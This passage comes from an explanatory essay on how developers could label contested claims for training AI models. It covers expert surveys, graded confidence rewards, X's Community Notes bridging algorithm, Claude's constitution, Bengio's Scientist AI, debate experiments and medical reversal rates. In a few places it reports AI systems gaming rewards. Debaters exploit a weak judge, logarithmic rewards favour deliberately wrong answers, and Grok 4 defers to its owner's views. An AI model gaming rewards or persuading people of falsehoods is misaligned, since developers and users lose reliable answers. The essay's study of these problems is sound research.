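A program that stored "likely" as 0.75 for both the IPCC and the intelligence agencies would misrepresent what at least one of them means. Both also rate confidence on a separate scale. The IPCC bases its rating on the amount and quality of evidence and on how far experts agree, while the agencies choose low, moderate or high according to the quality of their sources and reasoning. When an intelligence agency holds a view on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 with "low confidence", it means its information is thin or unreliable, so a developer who read the phrase as a low probability would store the wrong label.

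If no official body has graded a question, a developer can ask the experts directly. In 2024 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, published a survey of 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries on how the Covid-19 pandemic began. On average they gave a 77% probability to natural spread from an animal, 21% to a research-related accident and 2% to something else. About a fifth thought an accident was the more likely origin.

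These averages could serve as graded labels, and they are much more informative than a stored "no" to the question of a laboratory origin. However, they only record opinions at one moment. Many of the respondents will have read the same few papers, so under Goldman's rule their agreement counts for less than 168 independent judgements would. Some also work in a field that would face tighter controls if an accident proved to be the cause.

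Polls that ask only for a yes or no need more care. Metafact, a website founded by Ben McNeil, asks researchers about health and science and publishes how many agree. The share who say "yes" is not the probability that the answer is yes. If ten experts are each 60% sure that a supplement works, all ten may say "yes", and the poll will show 100% agreement on a claim that each thinks has a 40% chance of being false. McNeil also has a commercial interest in expert polling, so developers should judge such ratings by how well past ones have held up.

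### When the experts disagree about the number

A survey average can hide the disagreement that a developer most needs to record. Suppose four fifths of experts put the probability of a natural origin at 0.90 and the rest put it at 0.25. The average is 0.77, which none of them believes. If the developer scores the model against each expert's probability in turn, the average reward is still highest at 0.77, because the mean minimises the average squared distance. The model would learn to give that number without learning that the experts disagree.

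A developer can avoid this by storing the individual answers and rewarding the model for describing them. For example, a verifier can check the statement "Most of the surveyed scientists favoured a natural origin, but about a fifth thought an accident more likely" against the published survey without anyone having to settle where the virus came from. The developer could also use a wide spread of answers as the rule for placing a question in the contested category, but would still have to choose the threshold.

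Small errors in a confidence label matter little under the Brier reward, because the penalty grows with the square of the error. This weakens another complaint, that a label such as 0.7 is falsely precise because no one can say why it isn't 0.6. If the claims that experts rate at 0.7 are true 60% of the time, a model that learns 0.7 loses only 0.01 per question compared with the best possible report. A model that learned certainty from a hard label would lose 0.16. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 would be better only if such claims were true more than 85% of the time. So five grades, at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, would capture most of the benefit for contested questions.

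Coarse grades work badly at the extremes. A model that gave 0.9 to the link between smoking and lung cancer, when 0.999 is more accurate, would also lose only about 0.01. Yet it would overstate the doubt a hundredfold to a smoker deciding whether to quit. A logarithmic reward penalizes such errors more heavily, but both Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues found that it can reward a model for deliberately answering wrongly. Settled questions should therefore keep labels at or very close to 1 or 0, so someone still has to decide which questions are settled.

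A model's stated confidence may be precise but a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 270 questions and tested how well its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.56 when it answered at once and 0.80 after writing at most a few hundred words of reasoning. Even then, its average confidence in wrong answers was about 80%. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an MIT EECS article on Damani and colleagues' work, warns that a model which claims 95% confidence but is right half the time is more dangerous than one that is simply wrong, because users get no signal to seek a second opinion. Developers who train a model to state probabilities therefore have a duty to check them.

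### Doubt as a product

The most troubling objection is that interested parties will manufacture disputes. A 1969 tobacco company memo described doubt as "our product", and the industry did not need to prove cigarettes safe as long as the public thought the question was open. Such a company could never have gotten the claim that cigarettes are harmful labeled "false", but it might have gotten it labeled "contested", and every model trained on that label would have repeated it.

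Graded labels give a company less to gain from adding doubt, because a little extra doubt changes the label only slightly. They are also easier to change without anyone noticing. If q is the share of surveyed experts who agree, a company can shift it by getting a few friendly scientists onto the panel. Adding ten dissenters to a panel of ninety who all agree lowers the label from 1 to 0.9.

A label tied to the evidence is harder to change. Under GRADE, a dissenting letter affects a rating only if it presents new data or identifies a fault in the old data, and reviewers must explain why they lower a rating. This gives committees a way to apply Hand's distinction between disagreement and reasonable disagreement. Companies can still pay for studies, as the sponsored analyses of cancer drugs showed, but studies cost more than collecting signatures, and other researchers can try to repeat them.

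The objection also applies to labels that are only true or false, since a party that captures the committee can then set the answer outright. All of these designs depend heavily on who sits on the committee, because a panel drawn from one camp could call its opponents' best evidence "manufactured" and its own doubts "reasonable".

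## The case for labels agreed by people who usually disagree

A developer can keep any one camp from controlling the labels by using a claim as a reference answer only if people who usually disagree with one another accept it. Under this rule, health agencies and expert panels can still supply evidence, but neither they nor the developer can set the answer alone.

The best-studied system of this kind is Community Notes, which began in 2021 on Twitter, now X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

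### How the algorithm finds agreement

A simple majority vote would let a large camp promote its own notes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes how X replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm, which measures the approval that raters' viewpoints do not explain.

Each rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" or 0 for "not helpful". Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula for predicting how rater u will rate note n:

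r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u) is the rater's own generosity.
- i(n) is the note's own helpfulness, which decides whether X displays it.
- f(u) × f(n) is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's.

The program starts from the ratings alone, without any information about which raters are on the left or the right. It searches for the numbers that best reproduce those ratings, so people who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that this scale closely follows politics on X. The program also penalises large values of i(n), and a note with few ratings has too little evidence to overcome the penalty.

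X's public guide gives 0.40 as the basic threshold for i(n), although X has added other models and filters. Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. If the +1 camp's average rating is a and the −1 camp's is b, and we ignore the penalty, the formula gives i(n) = (a + b)/2 − 0.4 and f(n) = (a − b)/2.

| Note | Larger camp's average | Smaller camp's average | Average of all 100 raters | Viewpoint, f(n) | Own term, i(n) | Displayed? |
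|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | No |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.45 | Yes |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.35 | No |

X would display only Note B, even though it has the lowest overall average. The two camps count equally whatever their size, so the 90 cannot outvote the 10. Even if the larger camp approves a note unanimously, the note needs an average of at least 0.6 from the smaller camp.

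### Why agreement between opponents is evidence

The classic argument for trusting a group's vote is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its assumptions: a choice between two answers, a majority vote, and voters who are competent and independent. Competent means right more often than not. If each of n voters (an odd number) is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

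P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence assumption "notoriously violated". They prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds can still be wrong but do better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems* (2016), they add that independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. One reason is that the newspapers and teachers that inform voters also give many of them the same mistakes.

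Goldman's point about experts who copy one another also applies to members of one political camp, who share many of their sources. Agreement from a second camp with different sources and loyalties adds more evidence than more votes from the first, and his ratio measures how much more. Suppose the left is inclined to believe a certain kind of claim and accepts 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, while the right accepts 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Acceptance by the left multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.2, and acceptance by the right by 6. If half of these claims are true and the camps judge them independently, a claim that both accept has about an 88% chance of being true.

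A claim that the left accepts and the right rejects has about a 35% chance of being true, so a developer should never label a claim false just because the two sides disagree about it.

Opposed camps can also share a mistake. In 1975 people on the left and the right would both have agreed that acid causes ulcers, because the error wasn't political. The dispute about eggs is mainly about research methods, so a politically balanced panel might not represent the opposing sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports a second dimension of disagreement among X's raters, beyond the single viewpoint scale. This second dimension predicts their ratings even on topics that weren't used to estimate it. For eggs, a developer would need to define the camps by research method and funding, much as the diversity condition for trusting an expert consensus requires.

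### Accuracy and coverage

The notes that pass X's test have mostly proved accurate where researchers have checked them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X, cite a 2024 study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the study covers no other subjects and cannot show how many accurate notes failed the test.

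The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group and fierce critic of X's owner, examined notes on election misinformation. According to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, 74% of the accurate notes in that report never gained enough agreement to be displayed.

X displays few notes of any kind. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared when their status changed. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), 87.9% of about 30,000 health notes never received enough votes for a verdict. The first note appeared a median of 10.4 hours after a misleading post, and notes that received a verdict waited a median of another 7.2 hours for it. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 6.2 hours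 from writing to helpful status, but a mean of 21.7 hours because some notes took days.

These delays matter on a social network, where a false post does most of its damage early, but a developer can easily wait a week for a label. The disappearances matter more to a developer, because one who copied each label on the day it first passed would be storing many that disappeared after further ratings.

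Coverage can be low because too few people rate the notes, rather than because raters disagree. Miller and colleagues calculate that a note effectively needs at least 10 ratings before X will display it, and 54% of the undecided notes from June 2026 had fewer. A large developer could afford to pay for the missing ratings. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half and that raters' time is worth $15 an hour. At that rate, ten ratings on each of 100,000 questions would take 25,000 hours and cost $375,000. But a minute and a half is only enough to judge a short note with a link, and nobody could weigh the research on eggs in that time. *Two Fault Lines* adds that languages with few speakers may not have enough raters in each camp for any note to pass.

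### Training on community ratings

Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 that language models should write notes alongside people, but that only people should rate the notes. They also proposed training the models on those ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. An ordinary preference model trained on the 100 raters in the example above would score note C highest, because most people like it best. Li and colleagues would instead predict how different types of rater would respond, estimate i(n) from those predictions, and use it as the reward, so note B would score highest.

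They warned that if raters' approval is an imperfect guide to accuracy, a model may learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. It may also settle into one bland, inoffensive style, and models may write more notes than people can rate.

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025, and Li and Bakker ran their own from November to January. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters near the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human notes. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, and faster on the right. But X displayed only 13.07% of the AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes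 scored slightly better. Li and Bakker used existing models with written instructions, so their experiment did not test training on community ratings.

Miller and colleagues come closer to such a test. Their Community Writer includes a version of Grok, the company's language model, post-trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. In June 2026 the Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using 22% of the ratings. The daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers were introduced. These figures do not isolate the effect of the training, because other parts of the system choose promising posts, reject weak drafts and delete notes that start badly. They also measure only whether raters accepted the notes, so a model that had learned to persuade both camps of something false would score just as well.

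The predicted shortage of raters has begun to appear. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions grew 1.59-fold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of X's collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and then revises in response to contributors' suggestions. Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim, but X displayed these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone because they received too few ratings. The AI mostly adopted factual corrections and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy. A developer could similarly ask raters from each camp what is wrong with a proposed reference answer, instead of asking only for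 a score.

### True claims that one camp rejects

A rating of "helpful" doesn't establish that a claim is true, and one camp can withhold approval because it dislikes the claim's implications. The human cause of climate change is settled, but a bridging rule might leave it unlabelled if enough raters on one side refused to accept it. Hand's objection to the behavioural criterion applies here too, since people can keep a question open just by continuing to disagree. The rule would probably also leave the origin of SARS-CoV-2 unlabelled, which would be the right result, but it would do so because the subject divides the parties, regardless of the evidence.

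A camp that knows it has a veto may organise to use it. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate down a note refuting one of the channel's claims about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note lost its helpful status about a day later. Journalism researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by this channel and one other. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked, but people who vote on instruction are not independent. A developer could reduce the risk by choosing raters at random and hiding their votes from each other.

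Defenders accept that the system misses true claims. *Community Notes by X*, an explanation of the algorithm, quotes its designers as valuing precision over recall, meaning they would rather miss a good note than display a bad one. This priority is sensible for reference answers too, but it is harder to defend if the missing labels cluster in a few political subjects, because those are the subjects on which raters are least likely to prefer true answers.

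Wording may also cause some of the apparent disagreement. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. Raters called the AI notes argumentative or speculative less often. The AI writers may have picked easier posts, but the gap suggests that one camp may accept a claim in neutral wording that it would reject in hostile wording.

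The designers also care whether readers believe a note. Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that the team wanted notes to be found helpful "even by people who normally disagree". Readers' trust is a good reason to require agreement before showing the public a correction, but it matters less for a training label, because the model learns from the label whether or not anyone trusts it.

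### Institutions as sources

Raters who bypass institutions may still depend on them for evidence. The R Street Institute found that AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. In Li and Bakker's sample, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters, compared with 1.6% of human notes. The human notes most often linked to X itself. If both camps approve a note about a vaccine because they trust the same health agency, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the agency's own statement.

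Defenders can fairly reply that citing an agency does not give it the final say. A camp that distrusts the agency can reject the note, and the writer then has to find evidence that the camp will accept. This protects against an institution that one side already suspects, but it doesn't help when both sides trust an institution that is wrong.

Whoever writes the claims that raters judge can also gain control over the labels. In May 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, objected that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" who run the bots that write notes. By June the largest of these AI writers was X's own. Human contributors can still write notes, and 30% of the posts with a displayed note that month had no AI proposal. A developer's raters would have less freedom than those contributors if they could only accept or reject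 claims the developer gave them.

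## The case for training models to weigh the evidence themselves

Even a panel drawn from opposing camps gives the model a ready-made answer to learn. The fifth view is that developers should instead train the model to assess studies, sources and arguments for itself, and accept that it will sometimes disagree with an official body.

Training models to weigh evidence would help with the many questions that nobody has labelled as settled or open. A heart patient who asks about eggs needs an answer that combines several studies with his own circumstances, and no developer has stored one. A model that can search for evidence could also use a new trial on the day it appears, while a stored answer stays the same until someone changes it. In 1975, such a model might have given the bacterial theory of ulcers some chance of being right, although textbooks gave it almost none.

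### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has put much of this view in writing in *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document in training to create synthetic data and rank responses.

Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", with confidence based on evidence and sound reasoning even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. OpenAI's Model Spec directs models to reliable scientific sources for factual questions, but is less explicit about what to do when the official source seems wrong.

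The constitution also treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, as a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". By that standard, a model can honestly say that the evidence about eggs is unsettled, but it would be cowardly to say the same about smoking and lung cancer.

Anthropic expects to revise *Claude's Constitution*, but its passages on calibration, experts and cowardice have hardly changed. They differ by one hyphen between the January 2026 text and Askell and Carlsmith's undated web edition.

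Other passages limit this independence. On political and social topics, Claude should by default try to represent several perspectives where "there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Whether a question gets a single answer therefore still depends partly on consensus, although Claude has to judge whether one exists. Askell and Carlsmith also worry that a model talking to so many people could make their opinions more alike, and want Claude to be wary of promoting its own views.

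Askell and Carlsmith are even more cautious about Claude acting alone, because it often lacks context, cannot always check what it is told, may be the target of deliberate deception, and can repeat one mistake across many conversations. These reasons also apply to weighing evidence. In the UNESCO study of climate questions, models abandoned some correct answers after researchers showed them invented evidence.

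### Grok and the media

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, says it aims to build a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. The phrase "truth-seeking" has since entered US federal rules on the AI models that agencies buy. In 2025 xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In that July's prompts, xAI instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties when analysing current events or subjective claims, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. For a time, xAI also instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

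Looking for sources on all sides is good advice. The presumption of media bias is harder to defend as a way of weighing evidence, because it makes Grok discount media sources before reading them. A newspaper's opinion column on vaccines may deserve scepticism, but so may a popular post on X, and a model that discounts only the column has replaced one authority with another. The instruction about substantiated claims also does not specify what counts as substantiation.

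Grok 4, released the same month, showed how hard it is to make a model independent through instructions. Users who asked for its opinion on disputed subjects noticed that it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. Nobody had stored his opinions as reference answers, but the model still treated its owner as an authority. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion because it was an AI, so it looked for the views of the company or its owner. The company changed the prompt to ask for independent analysis instead.

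### Separating "someone said X" from "X is true"

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-workers propose the more radical step of changing how training data represents facts. Next-word prediction treats true sentences and popular falsehoods in much the same way. An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), argues that a trustworthy AI should estimate whether X is true, which is a different question from whether someone would say X.

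*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Before training, a program would rewrite every source as a set of statements and mark each as either an observation or a claim that someone made. Only direct measurements, the results of completed computations, and proven statements would enter the data as facts. Almost everything else, including most scientific papers and official reports, would enter as a record that a particular source made a claim on a particular date.

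The marking might work like this for the egg question:

| Source | How the system would store it |
|---|---|
| A laboratory instrument's reading of the cholesterol in an egg | A fact, from direct measurement |
| The result of running a statistical program on a set of records | A fact about what the program produced |
| A health agency's statement that eggs are safe in moderation | A claim, with the agency's name and the date |
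| "Eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease" | A hypothesis, with a probability for the model to estimate |

The facts come from roughly the same sources that a verifier could use under the narrow view. Supporters of that view stop there, while Bengio and colleagues want a model, which they call the Predictor, to reason from those facts and the recorded claims to a probability for everything else. A second component, the Explainer, can generate intermediate statements that bear on a question, and the Predictor averages over them to reach its answer.

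The reasoning should follow Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds on a hypothesis by the kind of ratio that Goldman applied to experts each time a new report arrives. Suppose the odds that eggs are harmless start out even. An egg producer pays for a study that would report "no harm" 90% of the time if eggs were harmless and 60% of the time if they were not. A "no harm" result from that study raises the probability that eggs are harmless to 60%. The same result from an independent study, with rates of 80% and 20%, would raise it to 80%. The Predictor should therefore draw different conclusions from the same sentence depending on who made the claim.

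A developer using this method would not have to build a verdict on eggs into the model, which would treat a change in an agency's position as one more piece of evidence. Bengio and colleagues also rule out rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers, such as a user's approval, which removes one cause of sycophancy.

The difficulty is how the Predictor would arrive at the 90% and the 60%. It can learn how reliable a source is from cases where a measurement or a proof later settled the matter, but there may be no such case for eggs. Two explanations could then fit the recorded statements equally well: eggs are harmless and the agencies are right, or eggs do some harm and the agencies share a mistake. Only the prior, the probabilities the model starts with, would separate them, and the developer influences the prior by choosing the model and training method. Bengio and colleagues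 accept that the probabilities can be wrong if the prior is bad or there is too little data. They also assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead the model, so a government that removed inconvenient studies could still bias the answers.

Someone also has to write the program that marks statements as facts or claims, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for it but no finished algorithm. A published table of temperatures is a doubtful case, because it is partly measurement and partly a claim by whoever compiled it. Their rule of treating doubtful cases as claims is prudent, but a very strict program would leave the Predictor few facts from which to learn whom to trust. The paper's main results are mathematical arguments about safety, so they do not show how well such a system would judge a dispute about eggs.

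### Letting a judge decide between two arguments

Developers can already use debate to reward judgement without a stored answer. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, a judge picks one, and the winning side gets the reward. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when an equally able opponent is looking for its flaws. This works only if the arguments move judges towards the truth, including judges who already hold strong views.

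Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 121 true-or-false claims about Covid-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. In each session, a judge rated a claim, took part in three rounds of discussion, and rated it again. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides using reference sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the comparison sessions, called consultancy, a single copy argued for one side, which was correct half the time.

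The table gives the percentage of correct judgements before and after the discussion, from 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise larger and more uneven gains, of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. About half of the mainstream figure arises because the adviser made those judges less accurate, and the sceptics' figure is not statistically significant. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges who had started out right kept the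 right answer. This is a harsh comparison, since an ordinary chatbot would usually be right more than half the time on Covid-19.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, though they were still not very good. The average Brier penalty (lower is better) was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, while a judge who always reported 50% would have scored 0.25.

The correct answers came from CheckCOVID, a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers also kept only statements that reliable sources could verify, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. So the experiment shows that argument can bring people closer to the conclusions of published research, but not what would happen if that research were wrong, or divided as it is on eggs.

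After debate, GPT-4o scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges. It scored 78.5% when the researchers gave it their participants' backgrounds and beliefs and let the debaters see that information too. The researchers also tested climate claims from Climate-FEVER, but only with AI judges.

A larger study qualifies these results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological subjects. One was supersonic passenger aircraft, which some participants believed had never existed. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general subject.

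Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing between two statements would be right half the time. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged. With weighted votes from several people, the results were better still, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges benefited from debate much less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers would have to use AI judges for most of them. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a debate, minorities yielded to the majority much more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse groups, they yielded more often when they were wrong.

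### How the developer's labels can return

Critics of the fifth view object that training still needs some signal of good judgement, and whoever supplies it may reintroduce the old labels. Suppose Claude writes two answers about eggs. In one it repeats a health agency's advice, and in the other it argues that the studies are too weak to support that advice. A person or model ranking the answers by the constitution needs an opinion on the studies to decide which is better calibrated. If the grader learned about nutrition from the agency's publications, the grader may well rank the first answer higher, and the agency's view would then serve as the reference answer even though no one had stored it as one.

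An outsider with access to the training data can find a reference answer of "no", ask who wrote it and have it changed. A grader's leaning would be harder to correct because it is spread over thousands of rankings, each of which may look reasonable.

Developers can reduce graders' influence by having them score how an answer handles the evidence. A grader can check whether an answer describes each study correctly, mentions the main findings against its conclusion, and notes when two agencies rely on the same report. Graders who disagree about eggs could still agree on most of these points. But an answer can pass all these checks and still give the studies the wrong weight, so this removes only part of the graders' influence.

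### Whether judgement carries over

Defenders reply that developers can teach models judgement on questions with checkable answers and rely on it to carry over to other questions. Medical students similarly learn from cases with known outcomes before they see new patients.

Some results support training models to weigh the evidence themselves. Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues each used a training method that made models' stated probabilities more accurate on questions not used in training. In their review of earlier work, Carro and colleagues describe two experiments that trained models through debate. In one, from 2026, training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, debate training led to less reward hacking than training on an AI grader's feedback. Reward hacking is when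 a model earns high scores without doing what its developers intended.

All of these tests used questions with known answers, because researchers cannot score a model on a question that nobody can answer. Carro and colleagues tested a more limited kind of transfer by showing people a debate on one statement and then asking them about a different statement on the same subject. For instance, someone who had read about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s might then be asked about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Carro and colleagues describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result gives no real evidence of one. The subjects were people reading one short debate, so a model trained on millions of examples might do better.

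What carries over might also be deference. If official bodies are right on nearly all the checkable questions, a model will learn to trust them, and it will bring that trust to questions where they are weak. Often it should. Suppose an official body is right with probability b on some group of yes-or-no questions, the model's own assessment is right with probability m, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the body is right is:

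b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + m(1 − b)]

Suppose an official body is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 80%, and their errors are independent. The body is then right in about 83% of their disagreements, so the model should give its own conclusion only a 17% chance. If the body is right only 70% of the time, the model is right in about 63% of disagreements. A model with good judgement should therefore defer to some institutions and contradict others, or defer to the same institution on vaccines and doubt it on diet. To learn when to defer, it needs to know how often each kind of official conclusion has later turned out to be wrong.

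## How often settled answers are overturned and how labels are revised

Medicine offers the best estimates of how often official conclusions fail, because doctors write down their recommendations and researchers sometimes test them later. *A decade of reversal* (2013), by the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covers every original article in one leading medical journal from 2001 to 2010. Of the 1,344 articles about a medical practice, 363 tested a practice that doctors already used. The team counted a practice as reversed when it did no better than a lesser alternative, such as an older treatment or no treatment. Of the 363 articles, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive.

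A larger follow-up by Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found a lower rate. It covered 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 1,644 tested established practices. The researchers checked each apparent reversal against systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question, and dropped 19 that the reviews contradicted. That left 396 reversals, or 24% of the 1,644 trials. Reviews confirmed 209 of them, or 13% of the 1,644 trials. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or nobody had done one.

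The rate also varies by field. In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

In a typical reversal, national guidelines had recommended thigh-length compression stockings for preventing blood clots after a stroke, but in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more side effects. Until 2009, a developer who used the guidelines as the reference answer would have rewarded a model for recommending the stockings.

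Some of the reversals are doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list breast screening for women in their forties as a reversal, because the American Cancer Society used to recommend it. In the trial they cite, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among women offered yearly screening, but the difference could have been due to chance. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an official panel, recommended screening every two years from the age of 40. A developer who followed each new authority would have changed the label on this advice from "true" to "false" and back.

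### Why the rate for accepted facts is probably lower

Neither the 40% nor the 24% figure measures the share of accepted medical facts that are wrong, because both leave out facts that no one tests, such as that the heart pumps blood. Researchers rarely spend millions testing a practice that nobody doubts, and journal editors favor surprising results.

Suppose doctors use 10,000 practices and 500 of them are useless. Researchers suspect many of the useless ones, so they test 200 of those and only 285 of the 9,500 that work. If every trial is accurate, 200 of the 485 trials will result in a reversal. That is 41%, even though 95% of all the practices work. The real share of useless practices could be higher than 5%, since some are never tested because everyone is sure they work.

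Other evidence comes from published conclusions rather than from practices that someone chose to test. In 2002 the liver specialist Thierry Poynard and his colleagues took 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published since 1945 and asked specialists which still held. The specialists judged 60% true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. But many of the conclusions came from single studies and had never been a consensus.

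A third estimate comes from Cochrane, an international organisation whose systematic reviews doctors regard as some of the best evidence available. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built a set of 16,501 questions, MedRevQA, from the summaries of Cochrane reviews to test whether language models remember outdated medicine. Each question has one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of the questions more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them, or a third. Those 512 form a second set, MedChangeQA.

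A changed verdict need not be a reversal, and the published totals make it possible to separate the two.

| Change between the last two different verdicts | Questions | Share of the 1,535 |
|---|---|---|
| From "not enough information" to supported or refuted | 237 | 15% |
| From supported or refuted to "not enough information" | 160 | 10% |
| From supported to refuted, or the other way round | 115 | 7% |

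Only the last row contains strict reversals, in which a contrary answer replaces the old one. Nearly half of the changes are in the first row, where Cochrane had already described the question as open. A developer with a category for contested questions would have stored no false answer in those 237 cases. The figures have the same weakness as the reversal rates, though to a lesser degree, because Cochrane is more likely to update a review when new evidence has appeared. More than 12,000 of its reviews had never been updated.

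How far a developer can trust a consensus therefore depends heavily on the type of claim. The risk of being overturned seems highest for treatments that doctors adopted before anyone had tested them in a randomised trial. Dietary advice has a similar weakness because it relies largely on population studies.

### Cholesterol and saturated fat in the US guidelines

Official American advice on eggs began with concern about cholesterol. An egg contains nearly 200 milligrams, and high cholesterol in the blood causes heart disease, so it was reasonable to suspect that eating cholesterol was harmful. In 1968 the American Heart Association advised people to eat no more than 300 milligrams a day and no more than three egg yolks a week. A US Senate committee adopted the 300-milligram figure in 1977. The government published the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* in 1980 and has revised them every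 five years since. The first edition told people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol, and the 1990 edition added a limit on saturated fat of 10% of calories.

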